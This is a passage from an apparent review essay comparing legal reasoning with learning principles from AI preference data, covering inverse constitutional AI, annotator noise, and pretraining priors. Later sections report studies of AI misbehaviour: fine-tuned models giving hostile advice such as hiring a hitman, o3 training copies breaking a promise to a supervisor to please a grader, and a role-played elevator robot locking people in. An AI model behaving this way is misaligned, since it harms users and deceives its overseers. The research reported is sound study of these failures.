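The researchers agreed well on a trial set of 200 texts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Justice and rights are rare in the sample, but HH-RLHF contains about 169,000 comparisons, so if the sample is typical, more than 5,000 of them concern justice or rights.

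However, the labels describe what a text is about, and people may choose between two texts about justice for some other reason. Two answers about the poisoned grandfather might both refuse the killer his inheritance and differ only in politeness. A learner could see thousands of such comparisons and learn only that people like politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which concern the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. If the paired responses never differ in some respect, people's choices between them contain no evidence about it.

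*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found this to be a serious limitation of the usual way of collecting data. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which had been prepared to express different values. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

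People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but 21 language models answering the same requests in English nearly always favoured secular and self-expressive values. By the researchers' measure, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. Careless answers may explain some of the human variation, since each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven requests. The models' uniformity is still a problem, because developers usually sample several times from such models to produce the responses that people compare. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15 per cent of sets of four responses included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values.

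Their remedy is to ask one model to write all four responses together so that they represent diverse values. This raised the shares to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither dimension. To see whether this helped learning, they had a language model choose responses according to one value at a time, then trained other models on those choices. When the choices were among ordinary responses, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, close to chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because a language model both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows what can be learned from the responses, but not how well a model would learn from people's choices.

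Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices in words.

But varied responses can mislead a learner in a new way. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning in this dataset by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the requests. A reward model might learn to penalise the topic even in answers to people who asked about it.

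### Turning choices into a list

In AI training, a constitution is a written list of principles for judging responses. People normally write the list first and have a model apply it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgments and try to recover a list that would produce them. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
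2. A program groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. It picks one proposal at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, or that apply to less than 10 per cent of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

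The researchers then ask a language model to predict choices using the list. Where possible, they test it on choices that were not used to produce the list.

They first tried the method on artificial data with known principles. One dataset had 30 comparisons, ten for each of three arbitrary principles: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often produced principles close to the original ones. But this was an easy test, because they built each comparison around one principle. The dataset resembles Bench-Capon's second training set, in which every refusal had only one reason.

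They next used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. With a list of principles drawn from 65 comparisons, GPT-4o predicted other choices about as well as it did without a list. The model already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so its success with the list is little evidence that the list explains them. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then agreed with 27 per cent of them without a list, and with 66 per cent when given a list drawn from the reversed choices. The improvement shows that the list contained real information, although a list that only told the model to prefer worse answers could also do quite well here.

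Findeis and colleagues don't claim that annotators used the principles. Some lists for the original AlpacaEval choices included principles favoring verbose or redundant answers, which probably nobody consciously wanted. They also warn that several different lists may explain the same choices equally well.

The 10 per cent threshold in the last step can exclude general legal principles that rarely apply, although it is meant to remove principles too specific to be useful elsewhere. The maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong, for example, is very general but bears on few conversations. The method would discard it by default, even if it explained every choice to which it applied.

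### One list, several verdicts

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how such a list produces a prediction, and separates three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator (here a model, not a person) decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines those decisions into a verdict. The executor is often a language model that reads the list and picks a response without showing how it resolved conflicts between principles.

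They tested six language models on each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, and PRISM, a collection of conversations focused on values and controversial topics. Each list had 30 principles. They compared the original method with a refined version that drops weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing a model where they succeed and fail. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices each executor predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50.

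| How the executor reaches a verdict | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| The majority of applicable principles wins | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| A single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed in only 73.4 per cent of comparisons. Given their accuracy, this means both were right in about 49 per cent of comparisons, both were wrong in 24 per cent, and exactly one was right in the remaining 27 per cent. So for more than a quarter of the choices, whether the list "explained" them depended on how it was applied. With refined principles, agreement rose to 78.4 per cent.

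Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both marked an original principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5 per cent of the time, so about eight percentage points of the disagreement seem to come from different readings of the same words. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0 per cent.

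The models used to discover principles also produced different lists. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 predicted 65.7 per cent of held-out choices using its own list, and GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0 per cent using its own. DeepSeek's list had principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships near the top. GPT-4o-mini's list had principles that favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues take this as evidence that predictive success doesn't single out one explanation.

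It is evidence of that, but much of the accuracy may have come from the models themselves, as it did with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. Under a majority vote, which prevents the executor's own judgment from affecting the result, DeepSeek's list scored 65.2 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8 per cent. The two lists may therefore differ more than they appear to, though with 400 test comparisons a gap of that size could partly be chance.

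### Why a list needs weights

Suppose the executor has a list of three principles, which favor responses that state the law correctly, are brief, and mention the details of the user's question. In the invented record about the poisoned grandfather, the wrong answer is slightly shorter and mentions the farm. It therefore wins two to one if the executor counts the principles equally, but the right answer wins if accuracy about the law takes priority. The list contains no reason to prefer one procedure to the other.

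A majority vote gives every principle the same weight, while a strict order of priority lets the highest-ranked applicable principle determine the outcome, as a legal rule would, regardless of how many others support the opposite outcome. Courts do neither when they weigh legal principles. Preference data, like the precedents in Horty's model, contain some information about which considerations outweigh others, but a plain list of principles omits it.

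Exceptions can partly substitute for weights. One refined principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", which settles a possible conflict between detail and brevity in advance. However, a learner can fit any record by adding an exception for each awkward case, a problem that Alexander and Kress used in their argument. The refined lists predicted held-out choices better, so at least some of their exceptions did more than fit past errors.

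But exceptions are an inefficient way to express a balance of many considerations. In a decision tree, each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, much like a rule with exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree reproducing a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or 32,768 for 31 principles. This result may explain why single trees did worst in their experiments. It also suggests that if a legal system decided cases by adding up many considerations, a short code of rules and exceptions could not express its law.

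A learner can estimate weights instead. Movva and colleagues represent the meaning of each response as a list of numbers and subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using only a few learned features. It learned 32 features for each dataset and used about four per comparison. A language model looks at examples of each feature and names it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

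The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across the datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A conventional reward model scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance while remaining readable. In 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment with written explanations, at least one of the features present matched the annotator's explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features that were absent.

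These weights can help correct a dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and the strongest examples of this effect were often proper refusals of toxic requests. Reversing the preference labels on 1,000 of the strongest examples raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where chance is 25, without reducing its overall performance. The data favoured the unsafe answers, so someone had to decide that the visitors' choices were wrong.

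The method also assumes that a feature counts the same way in every conversation within a dataset. The sustainability result shows why this assumption is weak, since discussing sustainability is a fault in some answers but the purpose of others. Moral particularists similarly argue that a consideration such as pleasure can count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another.

Other researchers learn rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking responses. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method that generates criteria from preference pairs and discards any criteria inconsistent with the recorded choices. It separates "hard rules", which are explicit requirements in the user's request, from broader "principles" such as sound reasoning. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a language model compares two responses on each criterion, and a function combines the results into a margin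 that should favour the preferred response. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria during training and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over rubrics written only by people. Such gains show that the criteria are useful for training, but not that annotators had them in mind.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asked its 16 annotators to give a short reason for each choice between two reports. It set no weights for its four dimensions of quality, so that the choices could show how people trade them off. It used the written reasons only for quality control, not for training.

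### Measuring discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, take the opposite approach. They start with 21 principles from an earlier project on constitutions and examine how annotators' choices relate to them. They borrow the idea of judicial discretion from Hart and Dworkin to describe the latitude annotators have in deciding which response is better.

For each comparison, GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, if either. The principles may agree, at least two may conflict, or none may favour either response. An annotator facing a conflict is in a position like the court's in *Riggs*, while one with no principle to guide them is closer to Hart's judge exercising discretion.

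The researchers applied this to the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of comparisons. From these, the researchers estimated a priority weight w for each principle. They used the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses:

P(annotator sides with principle c over principle c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

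In HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict, so people were treating them as principles rather than rules.

These weights are rougher than the ones lawyers argue about. The method records which side a principle supports but not how strongly the case engages it, so it misses Berman's distinction between a principle's weight and its activation. Free speech may have lost mainly in conversations that engaged it only weakly. The method also counts conflicts between two principles at a time, even when others are involved. If free speech were usually the only principle on its side and five were on the other, it would lose often and get a low weight,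 even if it outweighed each of them individually.

Even when the principles agreed on a response, people chose the other one surprisingly often. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. They also compared how people and models rank the principles, by measuring the percentage of pairs ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings would score 0 per cent and unrelated ones about 50. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for HH-RLHF and the second for PKU-SafeRLHF.

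| Who or what chose | Choices against agreed principles | Difference from people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9%, 14.4% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8%, 13.6% | 14.3%, 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3%, 50.3% | 71.2%, 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1%, 60.1% | 43.9%, 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3%, 6.9% | 36.6%, 22.2% |

The reward model learned much of people's ranking of the principles from their choices, which is good evidence that preference data contain information about the principles' relative weight. But the language models trained with such reward models ranked the principles differently. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to transfer what the reward model has learned.

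That conclusion seems premature. They measured a language model's preferences by showing it two responses and asking which was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write responses. A small model might write much as annotators would like and still judge other texts poorly. Llama-3's results were also almost the same before RLHF, so the training had hardly affected how it answered this kind of question.

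"Arbitrary" is also a strong word for the human choices. An annotator who goes against all the applicable principles may have made a mistake or relied on a consideration missing from the list. GPT-4o's judgments of what the principles implied may also have been wrong. GPT-4o went against the principles in less than 1 per cent of its own choices, but the researchers point out that it was agreeing with its own earlier judgments.

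### How far noise explains the low scores

Even a perfect account of someone's values couldn't predict her slips, so a prediction rate of 65 per cent is less poor than it looks. In the small study of repeated comparisons mentioned earlier, people confirmed about 74 per cent of their clear preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones. If a person's answers vary independently around a stable preference, and she gives her usual answer with probability q, then two answers to the same question agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives the highest accuracy any list of principles could reach in predicting her single answers, which is about 85 per cent for the clear preferences and 71 per cent for the slight ones.

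These limits come from different comparisons, and they may be somewhat too low because some of the changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals. But they suggest that noise accounts for a good part of the gap between 65 and 100 per cent. The arbitrary choices in HH-RLHF fit this explanation, since the reward models trained on them went against agreed principles less often than the annotators did. We would expect this if some of the annotators' departures were random slips that a learner can't predict.

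Noise can't account for everything. Conventional reward models predicted choices better than Movva and colleagues' features did on the same datasets, so the features missed something predictable, though it may have been style rather than principle. Errors in the human labels also can't directly cause two executors to disagree about what a list implies, because both are applying the same list to the same responses.

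People's inconsistency may also mislead a learner about their values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person rated the same or similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Such examples do little harm to the search for principles, since a greeting involves no important value. But in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, one participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with essentially the same meaning.

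These are ratings of single items, so they don't translate directly into error rates for pairwise comparisons. A rater can use the scale inconsistently and still prefer the same response each time.

In the second dataset, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. If so, collecting more labels of the same kind would not average out the bias, and a learner would give too little weight to avoiding harm. However, the scale may explain part of this pattern, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

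## What a pretrained language model knows before it sees any preferences

A preference dataset may contain no comparison that separates a principle from its rivals, but a reward model doesn't learn from the dataset alone. It starts from a language model pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes statutes, judgments, textbooks and moral arguments. The language model has therefore probably processed many discussions of the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong before any annotator compares two answers about a poisoned grandfather.

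### Selecting a principle instead of teaching it

This gives people who believe in recovery a good reply to the sceptic, which runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a model usable versions of many moral and legal concepts.
2. The concepts behind annotators' choices are mostly among them.
3. The model treats these concepts as more likely than the odd alternatives that also fit the data.
4. A learner that only has to choose among a limited number of concepts needs few examples.
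5. So a preference dataset of ordinary size can lead the model to the right principle, even though countless others fit the same records.

The fourth premise follows from the Occam bound, by which about 200 cases are enough to choose among 1,000 candidate principles at the 95 per cent levels used earlier. The second and third premises concern the model's prior. For two hypotheses, A and B, Bayes' rule says:

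odds of A over B after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose A is the maxim and B is a narrow rule that murderers can't inherit under wills. If both predict every record equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that initially treated the maxim as 100 times as likely as the narrow rule will still do so. Neural networks don't literally calculate these odds, but the formula shows that the reply depends on pretraining to favour one principle, since the choices alone underdetermine it. Goodman held that we favour "green" over "grue" because of entrenched habits of prediction, and a model trained on what people write should acquire much the same habits.

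Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to whole assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them.

### Moral judgments without human labels

In 2020 the first premise looked doubtful. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. The best model, after training on part of the dataset, scored 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test and 47.9 per cent on a harder one. GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored 39.3 and 32.3 per cent, where guessing would score 24.2. Another model, trained on pairs of events with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000.

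Newer models can do well on such questions without any human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four open models that had only been pretrained. Their method starts with random answers to a few questions, then searches for a consistent set of answers in which the model can predict each answer well from the others. On commonsense questions from ETHICS, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 67 to 96 per cent. Models trained further on their own answers matched models trained on human labels in most categories. They were weakest at judging which of two events is more pleasant, where even the larger Llama model reached only 82 per cent.

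This is strong evidence that pretraining supplies common moral judgments, but it is weaker evidence about hard cases. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which raters disagreed, so ETHICS contains few conflicts like the one in *Riggs*. The dataset has also been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on some of it. The new scores aren't comparable with the old averages, because the 2020 test often required a model to get a whole group of related questions right, while Alizadeh and colleagues scored single true-or-false claims.

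Evidence from inside the models is even weaker. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral content using OLMo-2's internal activity. The classifier worked even at the model's first layer, and its accuracy levelled off early in pretraining. But telling moral from neutral content may take little more than recognising vocabulary.

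Researchers now use moral tests to examine more than a model's final verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the model's reasoning, using 1,000 scenarios and over 23,000 criteria written by people. It reports weaknesses in leading models that are hard to predict from their size or their scores on other reasoning tests. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reuses 2,000 questions from the ETHICS benchmark to measure whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the benchmark's answer, without treating that answer as moral truth.

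### Small datasets with broad effects

If later training mostly selects among things a model has already learned, a small and narrow dataset should sometimes change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent. It advised one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50 per cent.

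Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching. The broad effect did not appear. They suggest that the model responded to the intent the examples implied, rather than to the code alone.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small part of the model's internal activity that was present before the fine-tuning. Removing this part throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The paper also notes that the original 20 per cent rate came from eight selected questions, and that the rate on a wider set of 48 was 6 per cent.

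These experiments used example responses instead of comparisons, but they support the selection argument well. Six thousand pieces of bad code contain no lesson about marriage, so the connection between the two, which nobody would want an assistant to make, must have come from the model.

The connection can also change as pretraining continues. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the OLMo3 models saved at different points in pretraining and trained them on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable, so a developer relying on them would have had no warning that the same dataset would have opposite effects.

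### A current model on freedom of expression

Law is a harder test of a model's existing knowledge, because courts publish the reasoning it should reproduce. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression. They collected 30 cases and evaluated 22. The Court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

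Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and rated its completeness from 1 to 5.

| What the model received besides the facts | Steps present | Completeness | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account of the four steps | 96% | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| An expert's account of the steps | 100% | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
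| An account the model drew from the Court's own guide | 99% | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |

The first row supports the selection argument. GPT-5.4 nearly always applied the right legal test without being given a description of it, whereas a network trained on outcomes alone would have had to infer the test from the verdicts. GPT-5.4 had further training after pretraining, but annotators comparing chatbot responses seem unlikely to have taught it this doctrine.

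The verdicts are much less impressive. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 17 of the 22 cases, and the completeness of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the verdict was correct (r = 0.08). The model had the structure of the principle but was weakest at judging how much weight to give each consideration. In a Turkish case about papers sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that a prison could treat printouts differently from published books, because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. The model missed this practical point.

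The sample is small, and about half the cases could have been in the model's training data. The students' ratings were usually within a point of each other, but agreement was weak after correcting for chance. Newer OpenAI models may do better.

### Values that no annotator expressed

The selection argument assumes that pretraining favours the values annotators hold. But a base model, the pretrained model that developers start from, can have leanings of its own. In an earlier paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores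 to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

The new study found a similar difference across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The reward models based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement more than the Gemma-based ones, which favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models already had the same leanings after pretraining.

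Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In further runs, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A gap between a third base, Qwen, and the other two remained after 100,000. Another group's reward models still differed substantially after more than 630,000 comparisons, though the group used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

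One-word answers are a crude measure, and a preference for "Freedom" may not affect how the model scores answers about an inheritance dispute. But we should expect this result if few comparisons in the data pit freedom against love. The annotators' choices would then leave the prior mostly unchanged, and the final scores would include a value judgment that no annotator made.

The base model can affect the trained system a second time, through RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting point. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result:

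probability of a response after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how much the score counts. Suppose a model initially gives the cousin the farm 90 per cent of the time and refuses him the other 10 per cent. The reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher, which means annotators prefer it 88 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the trained model refuses only about 45 per cent of the time. A developer can choose a larger β, but the annotators don't make that choice.

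*Value Drifts* (2025) examines training after pretraining in Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models. Training on example responses generally set the models' values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them. Different training algorithms also produced different values from the same preference data.

### Choosing a neighbouring concept

Even if a model has learned the intended concept, it has also learned others very similar to it. If the winning answers in a dataset all deny killers their inheritance, "wicked people should lose" and "choose the answer that sounds most like a judge" may fit those answers as well as the maxim does. These are all natural ideas that appear often in text, so a prior that rules out absurd hypotheses may still allow them.

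Wen and colleagues tested two closely related concepts, what is true and what sounds true. They showed models correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Both concepts fit the examples, but only the first gives the right answers to the new questions. The models switched back and forth between the two concepts as pretraining went on.

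The switches could be abrupt. In a related test, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the pattern with 4. The largest OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Larger models were generally more reliable, but they showed the same instability on harder tasks.

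A developer can separate two neighbours by adding examples on which they differ, such as a surprising truth or a sympathetic killer. But someone has to think of the neighbour first, as with Bench-Capon's single-condition cases.

### Knowing a principle and acting on it

A model can also select the right concept and explain it well, but still not act on it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this by asking a model to judge an action as an observer, then putting the model in a matching situation where it must act. Some models take actions they have judged to be wrong. The paper attributes the difference between these models and the others to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

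Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied one possible cause in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes will behave exactly like one that tries to please the grader. The researchers distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

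They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

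| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, so it was evidently capable of honesty. But its behaviour depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted than the early version's did.

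A similar trend appeared in the average of 14 tests on trivial matters of coding style. As the run went on, the models sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later models were just better at absorbing documents.

This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. It doesn't show that the released o3 behaves this way, because these copies had no safety training. It also doesn't show that training on human preferences has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues accept that training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and their method can't distinguish pursuing reward for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to something else.

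### Where the principle comes from

Pretraining probably helps most with transfer. A learner can often predict held-out choices from the dataset alone, but a dataset about wills gives it little reason to refuse a murderer's claim on an insurance policy. A pretrained model can connect the two because lawyers have written about both under the same maxim. The insecure-code experiments show that such connections can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. Pretraining also makes it more feasible to recover the rationale, because it supplies the right reasons, but the o3 experiment suggests that a model that knows those reasons may still decide by others.

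If the model does refuse the insurance claim, the principle it applies comes mainly from its pretraining text, and the preference dataset has only helped to select it. A developer could investigate this by training several base models on the same comparisons, as Christian and colleagues did. If the models give different verdicts on the insurance claim, the dataset did not determine the answer. Matching verdicts may still come from pretraining, since most base models have probably been trained on much the same legal text.

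The source matters when annotators disagree with the published law. Suppose they think that a killer shouldn't inherit but that insurers should always honour their contracts. If the developer collects comparisons only about wills, the model will probably learn the lawyers' maxim and apply it to insurance. The dataset won't show that the annotators would have objected.

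## Adding reasons, texts and authority to the choices

A developer could have learned of the annotators' objection by asking why they thought killers shouldn't inherit, or by showing them the insurance claim. Lawyers, too, use more than outcomes to infer principles. Courts publish their reasons, share methods of reading texts, and answer to higher courts and legislatures. Several researchers have proposed giving AI systems something similar.

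### What courts have besides outcomes

A written rule can settle far more cases than a list of decisions. Anyone who reads the six conditions of Bench-Capon's hospital benefit knows that distance matters, but his networks failed to learn this from 2,400 ordinary cases. The text still leaves some cases in doubt, such as whether a claimant on a day trip to France is "absent from the UK".

Published reasons can similarly help settle cases that precedents leave open, as a stated reason did in the invented inheritance cases. A ranking of two answers doesn't include the reasons for it.

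Courts also share canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes several that might help AI developers. Under the absurdity doctrine, a court may modify or disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Judge Earl reasoned this way in *Riggs* when he brought up the barber of Bologna. Under another canon, if a legislature adopted two provisions together and they truly contradict each other, neither has effect.

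Appeals help later readers distinguish mistakes from exceptions. When a higher court reverses a decision, lawyers know not to treat it as a guide. In most preference datasets, by contrast, a careless label counts as much as a careful one. But appeals could not have settled Earl's disagreement with the North Carolina court about the widow's dower, because neither court was above the other.

The closest equivalent in AI training is a constitution, a list of principles written by people. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises and revises its own responses using principles drawn at random from the list. Developers train a new model on the revisions. That model then writes pairs of responses, an AI judge picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle, and developers use these choices for reinforcement learning. The model therefore still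 learns the written principles partly from pairwise comparisons.

He and colleagues point out that the process doesn't check whether the chosen principle applies to the conversation. It also has no equivalent of legislative history, the debates and reports that help courts work out what lawmakers meant. Developers have addressed some of the other gaps. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's published specification ranks its rules in a "chain of command", and Anthropic's 2026 constitution is meant to give more guidance on conflicts between values than the original.

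### One rule, several readings

He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The model was told that a deadly virus had led the government to order everyone to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the elevator for their own safety. Although the law's wording had not changed, it later released them, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

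To measure such disagreement, the researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's original constitution and asked five open language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, the models were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. For two of these principles, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85 per cent.

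Unanimity is a strict standard, since five judges who each independently departed from the usual verdict 13 per cent of the time would fail to agree about half the time. The researchers also adapted the original principles, which were written for choosing the better of two responses, to judge whether a single response complies. It is hard to say whether help with a spreadsheet indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but easier to say which of two replies does so more. The results may therefore overstate the disagreement in ordinary Constitutional AI. Newer models might also agree more often.

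He and colleagues then tried two remedies. For the first, they wrote twelve instructions, based on legal canons, on how the judges should read the principles. These included a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to its purpose. Gray and Earl differed in roughly this way over the statute on wills. Without instructions, the models usually leaned towards the broad reading, though not for every principle.

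On the five principles that had caused the most disagreement, the models generally agreed more when they all received the same instruction. Many of the instructions increased agreement on a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

The second remedy was to rewrite the principles, as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the twelve readings. In one version, the program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated this until the gains became small. In another, it trained the rewriting model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for large edits.

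The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenter among the twelve gives 0.41. These are the best revisions, with the wording shortened, and the average disagreement over 5,000 new conversations:

| Original principle | Revised principle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
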